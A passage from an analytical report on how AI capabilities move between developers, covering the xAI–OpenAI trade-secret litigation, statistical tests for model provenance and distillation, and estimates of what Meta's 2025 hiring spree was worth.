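xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, some of whom had been in touch with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code while they were negotiating with OpenAI.

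OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that xAI did not claim he had sent OpenAI the code. It added that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture deleted his copy while on garden leave, before he started at OpenAI. These are a defendant's arguments, and Lin never ruled on the brief that made them, because xAI rewrote its complaint.

Beck Reed Riden's summary of the rewritten complaint, from October 2025, reported a much stronger allegation, that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, finding no facts in it to support such a claim. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Eight departures were not enough to make a claim of misconduct plausible in court, although eight moves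 in a month were enough to raise a statistical alarm in the previous section's example.

xAI asked for six months to investigate and try again. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI revised the complaint once more, and on June 15 she dismissed it for good. This time xAI relied partly on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin held that it is a routine part of hiring to ask candidates about past projects, and that this does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She also found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret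 lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

The ruling makes legal sense, since any employer might otherwise risk a lawsuit by interviewing a competitor's engineer. But a job interview is also a good way to learn what a competitor is doing. A candidate who describes her best project may reveal which approach worked, even if the company never hires her.

Lin's rulings leave open whether anything moved from xAI to OpenAI. At this stage of a case, a judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim, so nobody had to inspect OpenAI's code or compare its training methods with xAI's. The earlier order against Li also made the second lawsuit harder to win, because OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order and he never had a chance to use xAI's secrets at work there.

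xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and the appeal appears to be still pending. OpenAI wants xAI to pay its legal fees. It also faces a suit from Apple that raises nearly the same question about when recruitment becomes misappropriation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* notes.

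### Why few transfers reach court

These three cases all involve copied files, but that doesn't mean most transfers do. A company sues only if it suspects something, can find evidence, and expects to gain more than the lawsuit will cost. Copying files leaves logs, so it is much easier to detect and prove than the use of remembered know-how.

Lawsuits can overrepresent transfers through files. Suppose that 100 engineers take confidential files to new employers and 900 take confidential knowledge in their heads. If ten of the first group and one of the second end up in court, files will account for ten of the eleven lawsuits but only a tenth of the transfers. These numbers are invented, but the real imbalance could easily be as large.

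The largest transfers may never lead to a lawsuit. In a reverse acquihire, the start-up may sign away its claims before its team leaves. Other disputes end in confidential settlements, often before anyone files a complaint. Companies that go to court usually ask the judge to seal the technical details, which would be the most useful to an analyst.

Criminal cases are even rarer. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and criminal courts are often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case in the title, against the Chinese company Pangang Group, began in 2011, and the Justice Department dropped it in July 2026.

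Companies may also sue when little or no capability has been transferred. OpenAI, xAI's opponent in court, claims that xAI sued to intimidate employees who might leave. Although this is one party's accusation, a lawsuit can discourage departures even if it fails. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of transfers, and may be too high or too low.

### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

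Someone with access to a developer's internal records could look for transfers without waiting for a lawsuit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay about slowing AI development to a safer pace, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force.

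The pledges and the accord, as the press reported them, mainly concern the safety of a developer's own systems, and neither covers know-how that a developer receives from its competitors. An auditor who tests security might well check whether the developer would notice an engineer copying thousands of files. That would help the developer detect what it is losing, but the auditor would need a different assignment to ask where the developer's new methods came from.

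An evaluator with that assignment could pick an important method, find out who first proposed it and when, read the experiments that led to it, and interview the people involved. A team that spent eight months on failed attempts before finding the method probably developed it independently. But if a recruit proposed the finished method in her second week and it worked the first time, the evaluator would have good reason to ask where she learned it. The expert who reviewed Uber's software showed that an outsider can do this kind of targeted inspection.

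The Uber review followed a lawsuit in which Waymo had already identified what it wanted to protect. An evaluator at OpenAI would not normally know what xAI or Anthropic kept secret, so she might not recognise it. If she worked at several developers, she could make the comparison, but she would then know each developer's secrets while working at the others. The company an employee had left could give the evaluator a confidential list of methods to look for, but many companies would be reluctant to describe their best methods to someone who works at a competitor.

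Whistleblowers may know things that no record contains, such as what a recruit told her colleagues in a meeting. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Its protections do not extend to reports about the ordinary use of a competitor's know-how. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, so an engineer could use it to report that her team was working from stolen code.

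Public complaints by AI staff have mostly been about safety. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (The Spokesman-Review, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*). Engineers have less reason to report capability transfer, because much of it is lawful and their employer benefits from it. They may also not know it has happened. A recruit need not tell them where an idea came from, and they can forget the source themselves, like the laser scientists Collins interviewed.

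## Signs of transfer in the models themselves

Outsiders seldom see a developer's internal records, but they can often query its models and sometimes download them. If a developer started from another company's weights, the finished model usually retains clear traces of them. Training on another model's outputs leaves fainter traces. If a developer borrowed only methods, its model may look exactly as it would if its own staff had devised them. Transfer happens most often when engineers change jobs, and they mostly bring methods, so the most reliable tests, which detect copied weights, help least in those cases.

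### Descent from another model's weights

A developer begins training a model by setting its weights to random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this random start in a provenance test, which is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models started from separate sets of random numbers. The tester needs the weights of both models.

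Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to different patterns in the text. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 12 with unit 4,000, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers therefore have their units in unrelated orders, even if they learned from the same data. A model that a developer builds from existing weights keeps the order of the original.

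The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. In a layer of 10,000 units, unrelated models would rarely have an r above 0.03. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers. Each p-value is the probability of a match at least that close if the null hypothesis is true.

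Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B, whose weights Meta released. It found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold, provided the developer trained its model in the usual way.

The result also holds up well after further training. Llemma, one of the related models, was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 originally, and the match was still unmistakable. Other weight-based methods are less robust. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), earlier fingerprints largely track how similar the models' training texts are, so they can miss a descendant that was later trained on very different material.

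A developer could hide the origin of its weights by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses two sets of weights in each model, which must be shuffled the same way for the model to keep working. The test matches one model's units to the other's, separately for each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It does not give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were spread about as evenly as exact p-values would be. It also worked after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch.

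### One confirmed origin and one false accusation

In January 2024 someone leaked Miqu-70B, a model by the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said the company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues' test confirmed the link. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on the first Llama at Meta, so an analyst with only staff records might have credited the founders with the transfer. But Meta had released Llama 2's weights publicly, and Mistral could have used them without hiring anyone from Meta. The test identifies where the weights came from but doesn't measure what the founders knew.

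A poor choice of measure can also produce a false accusation. In January 2026 the chief executive of a South Korean start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from another South Korean company, Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, numbers that rescale the signals inside each layer.

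LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look similar even in unrelated models. Suppose that two unrelated lists each average 1 and typically vary by 0.2. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two lists point in the same direction, is

1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96.

Their correlation, calculated after subtracting the averages, is zero. *solar vs glm*, an online analysis of the dispute, concedes that LayerNorm parameters alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

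According to Digital Today, Upstage showed about 70 people from industry and government its training logs and the copies of the model it had saved during training. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the plagiarism dispute ended within days, with a public apology and a technical verification. Upstage could clear itself quickly because it had kept good records and was willing to show them.

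Any similarity score needs to be compared with scores for unrelated models. *modelDNA* (2026) gives figures for a fingerprint based on how widely a model's weights vary from layer to layer. The fingerprints of related models correlate above 0.9, but those of unrelated models already correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so a correlation of 0.6 is almost no evidence that two models are related.

### Testing a model whose weights are secret

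Most frontier developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders have to test the models through their outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a developer that suspects another company of using its model. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's own training run.

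Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should not reflect another developer's order. A developer who suspects that a model was derived from its own can take a sample of its training examples, estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and check whether the later examples score higher. It can also subtract an unrelated model's scores, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

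The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. If the correlation is 0.01, testing 10,000 examples gives a result one standard error from zero, which often happens by chance. Testing a million examples puts it ten standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 10²³ attempts.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that later training had badly damaged. The signal fades slowly with further training. The test still gave a p-value below 1 in 10 billion for an OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens, though it had to query the model with 64 million tokens of text.

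The developer can also run a version of the test using only text written by the suspect model. The method that takes the least compute needs several hundred thousand tokens of this text. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to retrain part of its own model several times. In small experiments, this second method stopped working after the suspect model was trained further on as little as 1% as much data as the original training used.

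Outsiders rarely know the order of a developer's training data. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester gives the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models the same short prompts, chosen so that the next word is not obvious, and counts how often each other model's first token matches the suspect's. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control.

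Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 30% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 22%. The gap is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it could have a cause other than descent. Two independently built medical models may agree because they learned from the same textbooks, and comparing them with a control trained on general web text would not reveal this.

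Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, all far smaller than frontier models. Between 90% and 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. Using more prompts revealed more real links but also more similarities with other causes. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported links that were real fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Heavy further training can also hide a model's true parent.

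Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. This is probably the greatest weakness of tests that use only models' answers, because frontier developers train on much of the same public text.

### Training on another model's outputs

A developer that distils another company's model copies none of its weights, so Zhu and colleagues' tests would classify the two models as independent. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compare the suspect model, or "student", with an earlier version of itself and look for a change in what it can easily predict.

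Each possible teacher answers the same prompts. The tester then measures how badly the student and its earlier version predict each answer, and calculates

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student),

where ℓ is the average prediction error per token. In an invented example, the error on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the error on teacher B's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The student still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes simple sentences. But it has improved by 0.4 on A's and only 0.1 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher.

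The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven models that other organisations had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In a separate experiment, training a student on just 32 of a teacher's answers was enough for the method to identify the teacher.

These tests assume that one of the candidates is the teacher. The method is much worse at determining whether distillation happened at all, which is what investigators usually need to know. It reports distillation only if the best candidate's lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold. The threshold that worked best for the researchers' own students classified 85.5% of those cases correctly, but only 53.6% of cases involving the seven outside models, little better than chance. The rate for the outside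 models rose to 93% when the researchers reset the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set it without examples from the true teacher and then left that teacher off the candidate list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

The tester also needs to see the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified it. OpenAI and several other developers hide most of their models' reasoning, so an outsider would struggle to show that someone had distilled those models.

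Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on three models of uncertain origin. DeepSeek-R1 was the closest match for QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dates fit, because Alibaba released a preview of QwQ-32B before DeepSeek-R1 came out and the final version two months after. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview were among the closest matches for DeepSeek-R1.

The result for GPT-OSS, an open model by OpenAI, is the hardest to interpret. The closest matches were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, but both may have learned from o1, another OpenAI model, so GPT-OSS could resemble them because all three resemble o1. GPT-OSS also had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used the much older GPT-2 XL instead. They describe all three findings as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

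A developer can make distillation easier to detect by planting a signal in its model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose words so that a student model trained on the answers is especially likely to pick up a detectable signal, with little loss of quality. This could help a company that lets a partner use its outputs for some purposes but not for training. The method cannot be applied to answers the model has already given, and other research has found that students can lose such signals in later training.

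### Shared methods and their innocent explanations

When a recruit brings only methods, her new employer still trains its own weights on its own data, and none of these tests is designed to detect that kind of transfer. An analyst can look for other resemblances between the two developers' models, but each could have arisen without a transfer.

**The same tokenizer.** A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and it can contain oddities that no two teams would choose independently. OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, for example, has a single token for the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. Another model with the same token almost certainly uses a copy. A match is much more informative if the tokenizer was never public, because anyone can copy a published one without a recruit's help. OpenAI published the GPT-2 tokenizer, and Meta openly based Llama 3's tokenizer on another one that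 OpenAI had released.

**Unusual design choices.** A shared arbitrary choice is stronger evidence of transfer than a shared good idea, which two developers may both adopt because it works well. An example is the same unusual number in a setting where many others would do equally well. Even then, the number may come from a paper or a widely used code library. Six of Zhu and colleagues' 21 models shared an architecture that Meta had published, though developers had trained them separately from scratch. Upstage's chief executive said that even a developer building from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture, as long as it doesn't reuse the weights.

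**Similar errors.** If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. More agreement than that could mean one learned from the other, or that both were trained on the same mistaken web page. Their developers may also have bought training data from the same supplier, such as Scale AI, so both models could have picked up the same grader's habits. Similarly, a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have picked that up from ChatGPT conversations posted online. An analyst should compare the agreement with that of several unrelated models, as Nikolić and colleagues do.

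**A sudden gain in the recruits' speciality.** If Anthropic's models became much better at biology a year after the AlphaFold researchers arrived from DeepMind, the recruits would be an obvious explanation, but not the only one. Anthropic may have hired them because it had already decided to invest in biology, in which case it would probably also have bought data and hired other specialists. The gain would be stronger evidence of transfer if it began only after the recruits arrived, was much larger than the gain in other sciences, and depended on a technique that only DeepMind was known to use. Outsiders can seldom check the last point.

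Independent discovery is common when many teams work on the same problem with the same published research. In January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, described their new reasoning models within days of each other. Both had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without searching through many possible solutions or scoring each step of the reasoning, two techniques that other researchers favoured. A recruit might have told one company what had failed at the other, but each could also have learned this from its own experiments, and OpenAI's release of o1 months earlier had shown both that such models were possible.

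### A licensed partner and a hired team

An auditor with access to both companies' weights could use Zhu and colleagues' second test to check part of Microsoft's claim that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without models from its partner OpenAI. A very small p-value would contradict the claim, while a large one would support it, but only for the OpenAI models the auditor compared.

To check whether Microsoft had trained on OpenAI's outputs, the auditor would need Rawat and colleagues' method, OpenAI's hidden reasoning and an earlier version of the Microsoft model. Neither test would detect training methods that Microsoft's engineers learned from OpenAI.

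A test could show whether Microsoft built a later model on the weights it licensed from Inflection. A positive result would be better evidence of capability transfer than the licence is, because a company may never use what it licenses. But the test would miss the transfer if the former Inflection team used what it had learned there to train a new model from scratch.

If a lab hires people without licensing their former employer's models, a positive weights test would be serious evidence that someone had copied files, unless the weights were already public. An analyst should expect a negative result whether the recruits taught their new colleagues a great deal or nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the recruits transferred know-how, and that the tests would detect only 5% of such transfers. A negative result would lower her estimate to about 49%.

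## Estimating how much a transfer was worth

An analyst may be confident that know-how moved without knowing how much difference it made. She could look at what the new employer paid, how much computation the know-how saves, how many months the employer gained, or how much better its models are than they would have been without it.

| Measure | What it describes | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
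| Price paid | What the buyer gave up | The terms of the deal |
| Compute multiplier | How much less computation the recipient needs for the same result | Results of training with and without the new method |
| Lead time | How many months sooner the recipient reaches a capability | The multiplier, and how fast the recipient would have improved anyway |
| Performance above the counterfactual | How much better the recipient's models are than they would have been | An estimate of what would have happened without the transfer |

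These measures can give very different results. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and a recruit knows a method that saves 2% of it, the method saves $200 million a year. A pay offer as large as those Meta reportedly made in 2025 could then pay for itself within a year. But at a typical rate of progress, the same method would advance the developer by only about four days.

### What the price pays for

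Part of the price often goes to the start-up's investors, as it did at Character.AI and Adept. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) cites legal research arguing that investors in Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI did well from their deals. It also cites a press report that Prompt AI's investors did not recover all their money when Apple hired the team. Two equally skilled teams can therefore have very different prices, depending on how much their investors put in and how hard those investors bargained.

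The buyer may also be paying for a release from legal claims, as Microsoft did with Inflection. That part of the price depends on how much damage a lawsuit could have done.

Some buyers pay to keep people away from competitors, which Caminade and colleagues discuss as "talent hoarding". Suppose a team would add $300 million to a company's profits, but would cost the company $700 million if it joined a rival. The company should be willing to pay up to $1 billion, but only $300 million of that reflects what it expects the team to build.

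The price can also be too low, because a start-up about to run out of cash may accept much less than its methods are worth.

### Measuring a compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same result:

m = computation needed before / computation needed after.

If a developer needed 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of performance and now needs half as many, m is 2. A single method can have an effect this large. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives a multiplier of about two for Muon, a published method for adjusting a model's weights during training.

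Only someone who can train models with and without the method can measure m directly. Large training runs are so expensive that developers usually compare small models and extrapolate, which can go wrong. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Some methods also save a larger share of computation in larger runs, so the same recruit could bring a bigger multiplier to Google than to a start-up.

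The gains from different improvements also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which several improvements together saved less compute than the product of their separate multipliers would suggest. A method that doubled efficiency at a recruit's old firm may therefore add much less at a new one that already uses something similar.

Some valuable know-how doesn't change the multiplier m. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep growing numbers of chips busy. An engineer who can do this saves her employer a lot of money on idle hardware, but the model still needs the same number of operations, so m stays at 1.

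Even a large multiplier is weak evidence of a transfer, because efficiency varies so much within companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the training computation, release period and developer of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to explain their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than small ones, but that factor could include outside help, since Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" as a possible source.

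With date and developer accounted for, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much from their computation as those at the 10th. If that variation roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two randomly chosen models from the same company would differ by a factor of ten or more about a quarter of the time.

Mertens and colleagues also found that computation explained 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Their data end before most reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and their measure of computation leaves out reinforcement learning. The result still suggests that a developer far behind on chips cannot reach the frontier through hiring alone.

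### From a multiplier to months

A multiplier becomes a lead time once the analyst knows how fast the developer would have improved by itself. Suppose its algorithmic efficiency, meaning what it gets from a given amount of computation, grows by a factor of g each year. A transfer gives it a factor of m at once. Without the transfer, it would have taken t years to get there, where

gᵗ = m, and so t = ln(m) / ln(g).

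In months, this is

lead time = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g).

| Multiplier gained | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 7.1 months |

The same method gains less time when the field moves quickly, because the developer would soon have found equivalent savings anyway.

The middle value of g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

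C = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give about 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Including statistical error, their estimates range from 1 to 50. As g approaches 1, the lead time grows without limit, because a developer that never improves on its own would never catch up with the transfer. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability, their central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

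Mertens and colleagues later produced a lower estimate. They found that progress shared across developers cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. This estimate excludes gains that individual companies kept to themselves, so it probably understates how fast a leading developer improves.

An older estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an objection by Whitfill (2025) that the true figure may be around a tenth of that. Even a tenfold reduction would lower the yearly factor only from 2.5 to 2.0, which would raise the lead time for a doubling in efficiency from about nine months to twelve. For recent years, a yearly factor of 3 to 9 seems reasonable, which puts that lead time at four to eight months.

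The formula also assumes that the developer's supply of computation stays fixed, but frontier developers keep adding chips, which would bring them to the same capability sooner even without the new method. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year from all causes. Doubling efficiency adds 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12, which equals about two and a half months of progress. The 4.6 months in the table is how long the developer would have needed to find the same savings itself. The shorter figure is better for estimating how soon a competitor will reach a dangerous capability.

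### A few months on a capability index

Outsiders who don't know the multiplier can try to measure the transfer through the recipient's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient yardstick because it combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A lead of four months is therefore worth

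14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points.

By the calculation above, a transfer that doubled a developer's efficiency would add about three points, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the error in a single score. Epoch gives Meta's Muse Spark 152.6 points, for example, with a 90% interval from 150.7 to 156.6, which is almost six points wide.

Looking for a change in a developer's rate of progress isn't much more reliable. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration at the frontier. It usually detected an acceleration within two or three months, but it also reported one in 38% of the simulations that contained none.

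A single score can also hide a specialist's contribution. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. If a recruit improved only her new employer's coding models, an analyst would be more likely to see the improvement in coding scores than in the overall index.

### Meta's recruits, spending and results

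Meta is the obvious case for testing these methods because it hired so many people from competitors so quickly. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, it rebuilt its AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, formerly of Scale AI. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) cites reports that Meta had recruited at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most from OpenAI and a few from Anthropic and Google. Later recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, both formerly at OpenAI, and several founding members of Thinking Machines Lab.

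Meta was spending heavily on other things at the same time. Its capital expenditure reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that this was nearly double the figure a year earlier. Meta (2026) expected to spend $135–145 billion over the full year. Kan and colleagues count five data-centre campuses of more than a gigawatt each under construction, though some of Meta's AI computing will serve advertisements and recommendations. In May 2026 Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks, which was too late for the first Muse model but could have helped later ones.

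Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and reviewers disagreed about how good it was. *Life After Llama* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on its index. On the firm's test of office work, though, The Decoder reports that it scored 1,427, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Kan and colleagues thought it trailed two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. On Epoch's index, it scores slightly above both, but the difference is within the margin of error.

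Meta followed it with two updates over the summer and Muse Wonder on October 12. Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", and AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model rivals the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Epoch collected the index data used here on September 1, before Muse Wonder's release, so the data can't be used to confirm that claim.

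### What Meta might have scored anyway

The simplest estimate of what Meta gained is a before-and-after comparison, which subtracts the score of Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 models in the index, from that of Muse Spark a year later:

152.56 − 133.03 = 19.53 points.

This credits the hires with everything that changed in a year, including progress that all developers made. A better estimate compares Muse Spark's score with Meta's earlier trend. Meta's best score had been rising by about 5.8 points a year since July 2024, so by April 2026 it would have reached 138.8. Muse Spark scored 13.7 points higher.

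But the earlier trend comes from models that did not reason before answering, and other developers had already shown how much reasoning helped. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, almost the same as Llama 4 Maverick. Less than a month later, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 139.7. DeepSeek published its method, so Meta's existing staff could probably have made much of that gain without any recruits.

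Difference-in-differences, which Singh and Agrawal used on patent citations, also subtracts the change at comparable developers:

effect = (M₁ − M₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

M is Meta's score, C is the average of the other developers' scores, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. The table uses the best model the index lists for each developer on the dates of Meta's two releases. The rises come from the unrounded scores.

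| Developer | April 6, 2025 | April 8, 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133.0 | 152.6 | 19.5 |
| xAI | 130.8 | 152.1 | 21.3 |
| Alibaba | 133.4 | 149.4 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI | 142.7 | 158.6 | 15.9 |
| Anthropic | 141.8 | 155.0 | 13.2 |
| Google | 144.6 | 154.6 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 139.7 | 146.5 | 6.8 |

The six other developers gained 13.9 points on average, and Meta gained 5.7 points more than that. This difference is the effect of Meta's overhaul only if Meta would have gained the average amount without it. The others' gains ranged from 6.8 to 21.3 points, so the average would have been a poor forecast for any one of them.

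Irregular releases make the estimate less stable. Epoch dates xAI's Grok 3 to April 9, 2025, three days after Llama 4 Maverick. Starting the comparison on April 9 would shrink xAI's rise from 21.3 points to 13.0 and increase Meta's estimated gain from 5.7 to 7.1.

The hiring also affected the comparison group. Meta hired several people from OpenAI, and if their departure slowed OpenAI, the subtraction counts the same move twice. The other developers also recruited from competitors, so the comparison could at best measure the effect of hiring more than usual.

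A synthetic control tries to choose a better comparison. It blends the other developers into an artificial Meta that follows the real one's history as closely as possible. The analyst picks weights wⱼ, none below zero and all adding up to 1, that minimise

Σₜ (Mₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ Cⱼₜ)²

over the period before the hires. Here Cⱼₜ is developer j's score at time t. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards, Mₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ Cⱼₜ.

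Meta had set a new best score for itself only five times by April 2025, counting its first Llama models. An analyst blending six developers' scores could match such a short history closely without learning much. The index also lists no xAI model from before December 2024, so she couldn't compare xAI's earlier progress.

Alibaba is a good match for Meta even without blending. Alibaba's best score was 112.6 in September 2023, 125.3 in June 2024 and 133.4 in January 2025. Meta's was 113.6 in July 2023, 122.6 in April 2024 and 133.0 in April 2025. A year later, Meta was 3.2 points ahead. That lead could reflect access to chips rather than hiring, since US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

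To check whether a gap is unusual, the analyst repeats the calculation for each of the other developers as if that developer had gone on the hiring spree. With only seven developers, Meta has a 1 in 7 chance of having the largest gap by luck. Meta did not have the largest simple rise in the table.

| What Meta would have done otherwise | Score in April 2026 | Meta's gain above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the level of Llama 4 | 133.0 | 19.5 |
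| Continued its own earlier trend | 138.8 | 13.7 |
| Risen by the others' average | 146.9 | 5.7 |
| Matched Alibaba | 149.4 | 3.2 |

The uncertainty in Meta's own two scores is about 4 points either way, if their errors are independent.

### How much came from hiring

Even a precise estimate of Meta's gain would combine the effects of the recruits, the extra chips, the new data and the reorganisation. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can't separate these effects.

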